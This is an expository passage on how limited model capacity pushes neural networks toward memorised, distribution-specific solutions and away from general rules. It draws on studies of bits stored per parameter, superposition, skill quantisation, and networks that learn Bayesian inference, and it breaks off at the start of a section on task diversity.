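# How limited model capacity favours the details of a problem distribution over a simple general solution

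## Background: capacity, problem distributions and general solutions

A pupil who has learned to carry can add any two whole numbers, familiar or not, using a short method that takes one small step per column. Human chess players have no comparable method. The rules determine the best moves in every position, but finding them by calculation would mean following every line of play to its end, and there are far too many lines. Players therefore rely on patterns from positions that occur in actual games.

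Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a database of known openings and estimated that chess masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. They describe this knowledge as "compiled search", the analysis of earlier players in a form ready for use. It transfers poorly to other openings. In research that they review, players did about one standard deviation better in positions from openings they specialised in than in positions from other openings, roughly the gap between a grandmaster and a master. However, Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts keep a moderate memory advantage even on shuffled material such as random chess positions, where a few familiar groupings still appear by chance.

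Whether a neural network learns a general solution or one fitted to the details of its problem distribution depends a good deal on its size.

### Networks, capacity and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out the standard feedforward design, in which the input passes through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a set of constants, and between layers the network applies a simple nonlinear function. The design fixes the number of sequential steps in a forward pass, which is one run from input to output, so an easy problem and a hard one get the same amount of computation.

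A model's capacity is the amount of information its parameters can store and the amount of computation it can do in one pass. These do not grow together. For example, doubling the width of every layer in a deep network roughly quadruples the number of parameters but adds no sequential steps. Estimates of storage vary with the set-up. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8.

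A problem distribution is the set of problems a model trains on, together with how often each kind occurs. (The number of different tasks in the mixture is its task diversity.) A loss function scores each answer, and a lower score is better. Write *x* for a problem, *p*(*x*) for its frequency, θ for the full list of parameters and ℓ(θ, *x*) for the loss on that problem. Training then looks for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

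L(θ) = Σ *p*(*x*) · ℓ(θ, *x*), summed over all problems *x*.

A kind of problem that makes up one millionth of the distribution gets one millionth of the weight. Problems that are absent from training, or far rarer in training than in the test, are out of distribution.

### Kinds of solution

A general solution is one procedure that solves every problem of a kind correctly, including rare ones. Carrying, described above, is an example. A distribution-specific solution does well on average only because certain problems are common. For example, a forecaster in a desert can predict a dry day every day and usually be right. Many such solutions consist of heuristics, such as "castle early" in chess. These are partial rules that need few resources and are right on some range of inputs, but are wrong or give no answer elsewhere. Others contain a lookup table, which stores answers to particular inputs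 with no rule connecting them.

Whether a procedure fits into a network depends on its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down, and its running time, which is the number of steps it takes to produce an answer. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries but needs only one step to look up an answer. The carrying method takes a few lines to write and one step per column to run. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by trying every continuation, but no computer could finish running it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple local rule. The rule is short, but an exact forecast many generations ahead requires applying it many times. A general solution can therefore be short enough to store but take too many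 steps for one forward pass.

Solutions also differ in when the computation happens. A direct solution is computed anew for each problem, as when a chess program searches through the moves available from the current position. An amortised solution is a mapping from problem to answer that is learned in training and then takes little computation to use. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) formalises this distinction. Each problem *x* has an objective *f*(*y*; *x*) that scores a candidate answer *y*, and the exact answer is the *y* with the lowest score. A direct method minimises *f* separately for each *x*, while an amortised method trains a model ŷ(*x*) to give good answers on average over *p*(*x*), for instance by minimising the expected value of *f*(ŷ(*x*); *x*).

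Amos's definition of an amortised method includes the distribution *p*(*x*), which is not needed to solve a single problem directly. The advantage of amortisation is speed. In Amos's example, a model of handwritten digits, the amortised component answered a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amos also describes semi-amortised models, which combine the two approaches by using the objective while they answer, usually over several rounds. A language model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought, also uses more computation per problem, because each token it adds takes another forward pass.

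An amortised solution need not be specific to one distribution. A network that had learned exact addition would answer every sum correctly in one pass. The distribution *p*(*x*) starts to matter when the network lacks the capacity for an exact mapping, because the mapping it learns can then only be good on average.

### Three reasons for failing on unusual problems

Writers on machine learning often use "memorising" for any failure on unfamiliar problems, and this runs together at least three things with different causes.

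In the narrow sense, memorising means storing individual training examples. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its section *3.6. Generalization*, illustrates this with a student who learns the answers to past exam papers by heart and freezes at a new question. Networks have ample capacity for this. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters on small photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on new ones, which is chance level with ten classes. More data fixes this kind of failure, because remembering an example doesn't help if it never recurs. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) isolates the effect by comparing a run that reuses a finite set of examples with an otherwise identical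 run that gets a fresh batch at every step.

A network with limited capacity still models the statistics of the distribution when it has unlimited data. Suppose it trains on an endless supply of new chess games. Individual positions rarely recur, but some kinds of position are very common and others very rare, so a network too small for exact play gets its lowest average loss by being good at the common kinds. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) uses the term realisability error for the error that remains when a finite-size model has infinite data and training has reached the lowest loss available to it. Jiao and colleagues use the term approximation error for the error due to the limits of the model class, and separate it from statistical error, which comes from a finite sample, and optimisation error, which comes from an imperfect training algorithm.

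Morris and colleagues divide what a model stores into information about its particular dataset and information about the process that generated the data, and they call the second kind generalisation. A distribution-specific solution reasonably counts as generalisation on that definition because it carries over to new problems from the same source, even though it fails when the source changes.

Training can also leave behaviour undetermined, even in a network of unlimited capacity. If no training sum contains a number above 1,000, a procedure that adds correctly everywhere has the same loss as one that adds correctly up to 1,000 and returns zero beyond. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out problems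 from the training distribution. They studied systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found that changes as arbitrary as a different random seed could leave ordinary test performance intact but alter behaviour on tests designed to probe it under other conditions.

The work of D'Amour and colleagues also suggests a way to tell apart the causes of a network's errors. If the training objective favours the wrong solution, networks trained in the same way should share the same defects, whereas if the objective doesn't favour any one solution, the defects should vary from run to run. Errors from limited capacity should mostly be shared, because problems occur with the same frequencies in every run. This is an inference, and a shared defect does not prove a shortage of capacity. For example, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on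 surgical ink, which doctors had put around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the rest of the image might lack, so a larger network would have had the same reason to use it.

### The claim and its limits

The claim is that the best model depends on how common each problem is if and only if the general solution does not fit within the network's capacity.

The first half follows from the formula for the average loss. If some setting θ* gives the lowest possible loss on each problem, every term in the sum is at its minimum, so no other setting can have a lower total, whatever the frequencies. For the second half, suppose that every setting gets some problem wrong. For any given setting, some other setting gets that problem right, if only by giving the same answer to every problem. The other setting is then better under a distribution that puts enough weight on that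 problem, so no single setting is best for all distributions.

For example, suppose the task is to compute *x*² and the model is a straight line, which has two parameters, a slope and an intercept. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest average squared error is *y* = *x* − 1/6. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is *y* = 3*x* − 13/6. Each line stays within 1/6 of the correct value on its own range, but at *x* = 2 the first line gives about 1.83 instead of 4. If the model has a third parameter, a coefficient on *x*², both sets of inputs lead to *y* = *x*², which is correct for every *x*.

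Statisticians have known versions of this result for decades. They call a model well specified when the class of models being considered contains the true rule, and misspecified when it does not. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) study covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between training and test but the rule linking input to output stays the same. They credit Shimodaira with showing in 2000 that for a well-specified model, given enough data, ordinary unweighted fitting is the best of a family of methods that reweight the training examples. Their theorem extends this to finite samples and to all methods, up to a constant factor. Unweighted fitting loses this advantage when the model is misspecified, and in some worst cases the best available method weights each training example by the ratio of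 its frequency in the test data to its frequency in the training data.

The mix still matters in the favourable case. The bound of Ge and colleagues on the error after *n* examples depends on how much information the training inputs provide about the parameters needed for the test inputs. A poor mix does not change which model is best, but it increases the number of examples needed to reach it. If the mix omits some problems altogether, the general solution is still a best model but may not be the only one, and the outcome is again underspecified. The theorems also do not guarantee that training finds the best model, because they assume conditions, such as a single lowest point in the loss, that large networks generally do not meet.

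Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so large that they are usually approximately well specified. This is plausible for many tasks, but least convincing when an exact answer takes many successive steps, because a network with a vast number of parameters can still have too few layers to carry them out.

The claim also fits poorly with what machine learning students usually learn first. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the common view that a larger class of models has a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error, which comes from choosing among many candidates with limited data. Similarly, *Dive into Deep Learning* teaches that if a class of models cannot fit arbitrary labels but does fit the real ones, it "must have discovered a pattern". This account is known to have problems with very large networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points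 out that it implies some architectures used in practice should be unable to learn at all. The part about small models has held up better. Morris and colleagues observed that language models memorise their training text until their capacity is full, and only then begin to replace particulars with reusable patterns.

Limited capacity forces a model to generalise on the textbook account, but to specialise on the account above. Which account holds in a given case depends on whether the general rule takes less capacity than the special cases it would replace.

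## How training divides limited capacity among problems

A trained network can store only a limited amount of information, and researchers have measured that limit in bits per parameter.

### How many bits a parameter holds

A direct way to measure storage is to train a network on data that contains no rule, so that everything it learns is memorised. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. They trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) on datasets of different sizes for a million steps. A trained model gives each token a probability *p*, and a standard compression method can write that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. The total number of bits this saves on the training data is the amount the model has stored.

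As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Models with 16-bit numbers stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, with individual models ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. Using 32-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. Morris and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, because training may miss parameter values that would store more.

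In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge language models store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Given the lengths of the lists they drew from (300 universities, for example), one person's attributes carry about 47 bits. They trained models on short English biographies of these people, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for a wide range of model shapes and dataset sizes when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter with 100 presentations.

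The two figures differ partly because they count different things. Morris and colleagues count every improvement in predicting the training data, on whichever dataset gives the highest total. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. The length of training also differs. A million steps with 2,048 sequences each is enough to show a dataset of 16,000 sequences about 128,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 presentations would add much, so this may explain only part of the gap. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe the lower figure as an estimate from quantisation, which means rounding the parameters to fewer bits. Quantisation was a separate test, in which rounding to 8 bits did not reduce storage and rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

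In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, the number of training passes that small transformers needed to memorise random labels rose exponentially with the fraction of capacity the labels would occupy. On the fitted curve, labels that fill half the capacity take about 85 times as many passes as labels that fill a tenth. Stopping training early therefore gives a lower measured capacity.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) uses random sequences to test adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. Adapters on several smaller models scored zero on the largest dataset. They had learned the overall statistics of the random tokens, which also reduced the number of bits needed to encode unseen random sequences, but 16,000 training steps were too few for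 them to store any particular sequence.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that storage grows in proportion to parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on between 45 and 49,920 random facts, showed each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched carefully for the best training settings. The smallest width at which a model learned every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute earlier, less favourable results to short training and limited tuning.

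However, their result covers only the width of the network and the parameters inside its layers. It leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every entity and relation, and in their experiments the vocabulary grows with the number of facts. If the vocabulary grows in proportion to the facts, the table alone grows slightly faster than the number of facts, so total storage per parameter need not rise. Storage per parameter must also have a ceiling, since a 16-bit parameter cannot hold more than 16 bits. Basareh and colleagues may have shown that the layers can be surprisingly narrow without showing that the whole model stores much more than Morris and colleagues found.

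A range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter is therefore still a reasonable working estimate for language models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) starts from that range to estimate the size of undisclosed models from the facts they can recall. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Training data is still far larger than this. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model holds 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth as much. Text compresses well, but not nearly by a factor of 2,000, so the model has to leave a great deal out.

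### Dividing a fixed number of bits

A simple model shows what a network should leave out. Suppose that problem *i* has frequency *p*ᵢ and that the network's squared error on it is *s*ᵢ when it stores nothing about it. Suppose also that every bit spent on the problem halves the size of the error, much as an extra binary digit halves the uncertainty of a measurement. This divides the squared error by four. If the network spends *b*ᵢ bits on problem *i* and has *B* bits in total, the task is to minimise

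L = Σ *p*ᵢ *s*ᵢ 2^(−2*b*ᵢ), subject to Σ *b*ᵢ = *B* and every *b*ᵢ ≥ 0.

A little more capacity for problem *i* lowers the loss at a rate of (2 ln 2) · *p*ᵢ *s*ᵢ 2^(−2*b*ᵢ). If this rate is higher for one problem than for another that also has bits, moving capacity from the second to the first reduces the total. At the optimum, then, the quantity *p*ᵢ *s*ᵢ 2^(−2*b*ᵢ) has the same value *v* for every problem that receives any bits. Solving for *b*ᵢ gives ½ log₂(*p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / *v*). This is negative when *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ is below *v*, and since a problem cannot receive a negative number of bits, it gets none:

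*b*ᵢ = max(0, ½ log₂(*p*ᵢ *s*ᵢ / *v*)).

The budget *B* determines *v*, the value at which the bits add up to *B*. A smaller budget raises *v* and puts more problems below the threshold.

Suppose two problems have frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, and *s* = 1 for both. With 3 bits to divide between them, *v* is 0.0375. The common problem gets 2.29 bits and the rare one gets 0.71.

| Budget | Bits for the common problem | Bits for the rare problem | Error on the common problem | Error on the rare problem |
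|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 2.29 | 0.71 | 0.042 | 0.375 |
| 10 bits | 5.79 | 4.21 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

The rare problem gets no bits until the budget exceeds about 1.58 bits. Beyond that point, the two problems share every additional bit equally. The error on the rare problem stays nine times as large as the error on the common one, because the error on any problem that receives bits is *v*/*p*ᵢ. Both errors keep shrinking, so the difference eventually stops mattering in practice.

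The benefit of dividing capacity in this way depends on the problem distribution. With 3 bits, the network's average error is 0.075, compared with 0.125 for an equal split. Swapping the two frequencies without retraining raises its average error to about 0.34, which is much worse than an equal split would give.

Frequency enters the formula only through the product *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. Training can therefore give capacity to a rare problem if ignoring it raises the loss enough, and give little to a common one if a crude answer is nearly right. Doubling either factor adds half a bit at a given *v*.

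Information theorists know this solution as reverse water-filling. It comes from rate-distortion theory, the study of compression that gives up some accuracy to save bits. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2024) applies the same theory to an agent that learns by acting. The agent chooses what to learn so as to maximise its expected utility, subject to a limit of *R* bits of information about its environment. A heavier penalty on each bit makes the best target simpler and less useful, and in the limit the agent chooses at random. The agent is limited in what it can learn, and a trained network in what it can hold, but both limits produce a trade-off between accuracy and bits.

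The formula's main assumption is that the problems share no structure, so a bit used for one doesn't help with another. This is reasonable for the birthdays of unrelated people but wrong for sums, where a single carrying procedure works for every case. A shared procedure competes with the special cases for capacity, but its benefit is the total across all of them. Basareh and colleagues found a modest version of this effect with facts. Their transformers could memorise more when some relations were symmetric or followed from two others.

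Two other assumptions of the model are not quite true: that capacity can move freely between problems in any amount, and that training finds the best division. Storing half a fact may be useless, and bits do not measure the other part of capacity, which is the number of successive steps in a forward pass.

Language models favour text that appears often in their training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that verbatim memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a passage is repeated in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li tested competition for capacity more directly by mixing useful biographies with "junk" text in a ratio of one to seven. The junk reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each useful fact was presented 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each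 was presented 1,000 times.

The network was the same size at 100 presentations as at 1,000, so part of the damage must come from how training proceeds when useful facts are a small share of the data, rather than from limited storage. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding a special token at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss at 100 presentations from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token made the useful facts easy to tell apart from the junk without making them more common, which suggests that the division of capacity depends on how well a network can recognise different kinds of problem as well as on how common they are.

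### Features that share a network's dimensions

Small artificial networks make the division of capacity visible. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies a network that has to squeeze a list of numbers, called features, through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features and then recover the list. The network stores each feature as a direction in the narrow layer. If *W*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, the reconstruction is

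x̂ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W*x + *b*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is a sum of squared errors, each multiplied by an importance that the experimenter chooses. Importance therefore does the work that frequency and cost do together in the allocation formula.

If every feature is usually active, the network does best by giving each of the most important features its own dimension and dropping the others. When features are sparse, meaning that each is zero most of the time, the network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with each other only when they are active together, which is rare for sparse features. With five features and two dimensions, for example, the least important feature still has no direction when each feature is zero 80% of the time, but all five have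 directions at 90%.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) turns this into a measure of how much of the layer each feature gets:

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)².

A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has *C*ᵢ = 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have ½ each. A feature the network ignores has a capacity of zero. Scaling or rotating all the features together does not change their capacities, so the measure describes how features share the layer, regardless of which neurons they use. The paper finds the best division for six features and three neurons, both analytically and by training, and maps how one feature's share depends on sparsity and its relative importance.

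The resulting division resembles the formula for bits, with a few differences. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a toy model of this kind can give the most important features a full dimension each, the least important nothing, and those in between a fraction of a dimension. Features receive fractions only if the inputs have heavier tails than the bell curve, as sparse inputs do. Otherwise, each feature gets a full dimension or nothing. A feature also cannot use more than one dimension, so greater importance eventually brings it no more capacity, whereas the formula for bits has no such ceiling.

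*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reran the toy model and included a control with as many dimensions as features. In the control, every feature got its own dimension and the loss was close to zero at all seven levels of sparsity, as one would expect if the details of the distribution matter only when capacity is short. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of features were in superposition even when each was zero only 30% of the time.

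The most extreme setting, with 160 features in 20 dimensions and each feature zero 99% of the time, produced a result the researchers had not planned for. Every feature had a capacity of about 0.08, low enough to count as dropped under their classification. Yet the directions were long and the reconstruction error was low. The network was spreading all its features thinly over the whole layer, which works when so few are active at once. Features with a low share of capacity can therefore still be reconstructed well, and in this case a capacity threshold does not separate stored features from ignored ones.

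These toy networks only store and recover numbers, and the experimenter knows what the features are. In larger networks, researchers have to infer the features with a second model, so feature counts depend partly on how well that model works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes this limitation in experiments with adversarial training, in which networks learn from inputs altered to mislead them. The number of inferred features grew on simple tasks with ample capacity and shrank when the task was complex or capacity was restricted. This agrees with the toy models, but the inference method may partly explain the pattern.

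### Skills learned in order of use

Features can share a dimension, but some abilities may be closer to all or nothing. The quantization model of scaling, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats what a network learns as a list of separate skills and supposes that it learns them in order of use. (This has nothing to do with the rounding of parameters.)

Suppose the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(1+α), where α is a positive number. This is a power law, with a few very common skills and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose also that every skill takes up the same capacity and removes the same amount of error each time it is needed. A network with room for *n* skills then does best to hold the *n* most common. The remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it lacks, which for large *n* is roughly proportional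 to *n*^−α.

If α is 0.5, halving the remaining loss takes four times as many skills. Average loss then falls smoothly as networks grow, even though each skill is learned suddenly. The smooth curve doesn't show that a larger network of this kind improves only on rarer problems, because the smaller network already solved the common ones.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that every skill takes up the same amount of capacity. If skills vary in size, training should favour those that reduce the loss most per bit, so a rare skill that needs few bits can be learned before a common one that needs many. Treating skills as separate has the same weakness as the formula for bits, because many abilities depend on others or overlap with them. It is also hard to say in advance what counts as a single skill in ordinary language, so the model is difficult to test outside artificial tasks.

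A clear order of learning would not prove a shortage of capacity, because common skills get more practice and a network with plenty of spare room would still tend to learn them first. Training such a network for longer, or on more examples of the rare skill, would be enough for it to learn that skill too. Allen-Zhu and Li's result at 100 and 1,000 presentations shows how large the effect of practice can be. To establish that capacity is the cause, an experiment has to vary the size of the network while keeping the problems the same.

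### A small network that learns to apply Bayes' rule

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) used such a comparison in *A theory of learning to infer* to explain a puzzle about human judgement. Dasgupta's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2019), gives a full account of the same work.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. With two hypotheses it takes a simple form. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, the likelihood ratio says how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and multiplying the two gives the posterior odds. In logarithms, the rule is an addition:

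log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

Suppose one urn holds 60% red balls and 40% blue, a second holds the reverse, and someone flips a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws balls from it, replacing each one. Each red ball multiplies the odds that it is the first urn by 1.5, and each blue ball divides them by 1.5. If the sample has three more red balls than blue, the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a 77% probability that it is the first urn.

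People depart from this rule in two ways that seem to conflict. In early experiments by the psychologist Ward Edwards and his students, people changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later found that people neglect the prior. They described a man called Jack and asked for the probability that he was an engineer. One group was told that he came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. The average answers were 0.5 and 0.55, although the prior should have made a large difference.

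Researchers describe both tendencies by putting weights into the rule:

log posterior odds = α_P · log prior odds + α_L · log likelihood ratio.

A perfect reasoner has α_P = α_L = 1. A reasoner neglects the prior if α_P is below 1 and the evidence if α_L is below 1.

Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that people answer such questions with an amortised solution, a learned mapping that is good on average over the questions they have met. They modelled it with a feedforward network that has one small hidden layer. Its inputs are the prior, the make-up of the urns and the balls drawn, and its output is a probability. Training looks for the parameters φ that minimise the expected value, over the distribution of queries, of

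D[Q_φ(*h*|*d*) ‖ P(*h*|*d*)],

where *d* is the query, *h* a hypothesis, Q the network's answer, P the answer from Bayes' rule, and D a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This is the average loss from the background section, applied to questions about probability, so the network becomes most accurate on common queries.

The first test used the questions from 15 published experiments on urns and similar devices. Dasgupta trained a network with two hidden units on each experiment's questions, plus some random ones. Like the human participants, the network gave too little weight to both the evidence and the prior. It underweighted the evidence more when samples were large and when the urns were very different from each other. This happened because its answers barely changed once the correct log odds passed about 5 in either direction.

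With eight hidden units instead of two, the network's answers almost exactly matched Bayes' rule. The weight on the evidence was close to 1 throughout, and neglect of the prior mostly disappeared. Both networks got the same questions, so the smaller network's errors came from its limited capacity.

The mix of queries determined where those errors fell. In another run with two hidden units, 90% of the queries had nearly equal numbers of red and blue balls, so the evidence hardly favoured either urn. The network was accurate when the odds were nearly even, but its answers all had log odds between about −1 and +1, even when the correct log odds were far outside that range. It fitted the common queries by giving up accuracy on the rare ones, as the allocation formula would suggest.

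It may seem odd that a network should fail to learn Bayes' rule, which fits on one line. The rule is short because ordinary mathematical notation already includes logarithms, multiplication and division. The network has none of these operations. It receives probabilities and counts, and each hidden unit can only form a weighted sum of them and pass it through one fixed nonlinear function. For the urns, the network has to approximate

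log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + (*N*_red − *N*_blue) · log(θ / (1 − θ)),

where *p* is the prior probability of the mostly red urn and θ is the share of the main colour in each urn. This contains two curves and a product of two inputs. Two hidden units cannot follow that shape over the whole range, though they can come close in the part where most queries lie. Eight units were enough for the range tested. Whether a rule fits within a network's capacity therefore depends on how long the rule is when written in the network's own operations.

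A network that has to simplify will keep the inputs that best predict the answer. Dale Griffin and Tversky asked people to judge which way a coin was biased after a number of spins. People gave the proportion of heads a weight of 0.81 and the number of spins a weight of 0.31, although both should have had a weight of 1. Dasgupta's network also gave more weight to the proportion of heads (0.67) than to the number of spins (0.48). Across the questions in that study, the proportion of heads explained much more of the variation in the correct answer than the number of spins did.

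#### The experiment on people

If people also adapt to the mix of queries, changing the mix should change what they neglect. Dasgupta and colleagues recruited 201 people online for a game of ten blocks with ten trials each. On every trial, a wheel of fortune picked one of two urns, someone drew a ball from it, and the participant judged which urn the ball came from. The wheel provided the prior and the colours of the balls the evidence.

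In the first eight blocks, one group of participants had an informative wheel and uninformative balls. The wheel favoured one urn with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, while the proportion of blue balls was 0.5 or 0.6. These numbers were swapped for the other group. Both groups then answered the same kinds of test question in the last two blocks.

| | Weight on the prior | Weight on the evidence |
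|---|---|---|
| People, after informative priors | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| People, after informative evidence | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Network, after informative priors | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Network, after informative evidence | 0.29 | 0.71 |

People gave more weight to whichever source had been more useful to them. The change was 0.10 for the prior (*p* = 0.01) and 0.22 for the evidence (*p* < 0.001). Networks trained on the same trials shifted in the same direction, but by about 0.5 in each case. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect in people but greatly overestimates its size. People may have more capacity for this task than the network, or they may combine learned habits with some fresh calculation. They also had a lifetime of other experience, which eighty trials could hardly outweigh.

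The same idea explains why results differ between experimental designs. In one well-known problem, a witness identifies a taxi as green in a city where 85% of taxis are blue. People give the 85% more weight if they answer versions with different percentages than if they see only one. The network also gave the percentage more weight when its training included different values, and ignored it completely when its training included only one. Dasgupta acknowledges that training on only one value is an extreme assumption.

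That last result, however, could occur without limited capacity. If the percentage never changes during training, the training data don't determine how the network should use it, and even a very large network could ignore it without increasing its training error. The comparison between two and eight hidden units is much better evidence for an effect of capacity.

The theory also covers out-of-distribution questions. Other researchers had found that people reason more accurately about medical and similar problems when the numbers are realistic than when they are implausible, although Bayes' rule is equally easy to apply to both. Dasgupta trained networks on queries whose answers followed one distribution, then tested them on queries with answers from either the same distribution or a different one. The correlation between the networks' answers and the correct ones was 0.78 when the distribution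 was the same and 0.14 when it was different.

None of the human results shows that people are limited by capacity. *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* offers another explanation. Its networks came closer to optimal inference as they trained on more trials, so people and animals who fall short of it in a laboratory task may simply have had too little practice. A learner with ample capacity but little practice would also be best at the questions it had seen most. Eighty trials on a narrow mix of questions cannot distinguish the two explanations. Long training on a broad and even mix could, because the errors should fade if people only lacked practice, whereas some should remain if their capacity is limited.

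## When a general rule beats stored special cases

The allocation formula deals with unrelated problems, but many problems can share one general rule. Whether the rule is worth the capacity it uses depends on how many special cases would fit in the same capacity and how often those cases come up.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 types of problem, and the frequency of each type is proportional to 1/rank. The most common type then comes up twice as often as the second and a hundred times as often as the last. A special trick uses 1 unit of capacity and solves one type completely. A general solver uses 40 units and works on every type.

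A network with 20 units is too small to hold the general solver, so it does best by storing tricks for the 20 most common problem types, which make up 69% of all problems. A network with 40 units can hold either 40 tricks, which cover 82% of problems, or the solver. If the solver is exact, it scores 100% regardless of how common each type is.

Suppose a solver small enough to fit into 40 units is right only 60% of the time on every type of problem. With 40 units, the network would then solve 82% of problems using tricks, but only 60% using the solver. With 60 units, it could also combine the two, using tricks for the 20 most common types and the solver for the rest. That gives 69% plus 60% of the remaining 31%, or 88%, which is still slightly worse than the 90% that 60 tricks would cover.

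If all types are equally common, using the same solver gives better results than tricks alone at both budgets. With 40 units, the solver scores 60% and the tricks score 40%. With 60 units, the solver combined with tricks scores 68%, compared with 60% for tricks alone.

To find the general condition, write *F*(*n*) for the share of problems that belong to the *n* most common types. Let *B* be the budget, *C* the solver's cost and *a* its accuracy. A network that can afford the solver does better with it if

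*F*(*B* − *C*) + *a* · (1 − *F*(*B* − *C*)) > *F*(*B*).

The left side is the score of the solver together with as many tricks as the leftover capacity allows, and the right side is the score of tricks alone. Solving for *a* gives the accuracy that the solver needs:

*a* > (*F*(*B*) − *F*(*B* − *C*)) / (1 − *F*(*B* − *C*)).

| Budget | Tricks alone, frequency 1/rank | Accuracy the solver needs, frequency 1/rank | Accuracy the solver needs, all types equally common |
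|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 82% | 82% | 40% |
| 60 units | 90% | 68% | 50% |
| 80 units | 96% | 76% | 67% |
| 100 units | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whether a solver beats stored tricks therefore depends on how much capacity it needs, how accurate it is within the network's limits, and how concentrated the distribution is. If an exact solver needed only 5 units, it would be the better use of even a 5-unit network, since five tricks would cover just 44% of problems. A more concentrated distribution favours the tricks. If frequency were proportional to 1/rank², 40 tricks would cover 99% of problems, and a 40-unit solver would have to be almost perfect to match them.

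More capacity does not always favour the solver either. Even when all types are equally common, tricks alone do better at 80 units, where 80 tricks cover 80% of problems and the 60% solver combined with tricks covers only 76%. At that size, the network has room for tricks for most of the types that the solver would have handled badly.

The example specifies how much capacity the rule and the special cases need. In a real network, researchers don't know in advance how much capacity a rule needs and have to infer it from the solution that training finds.

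### How many tasks it takes to learn the rule

Storing special cases takes more capacity as their number grows. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) increased the number of special cases for transformers that learn in context, meaning that they work out a task from examples in their input without any change to their parameters.

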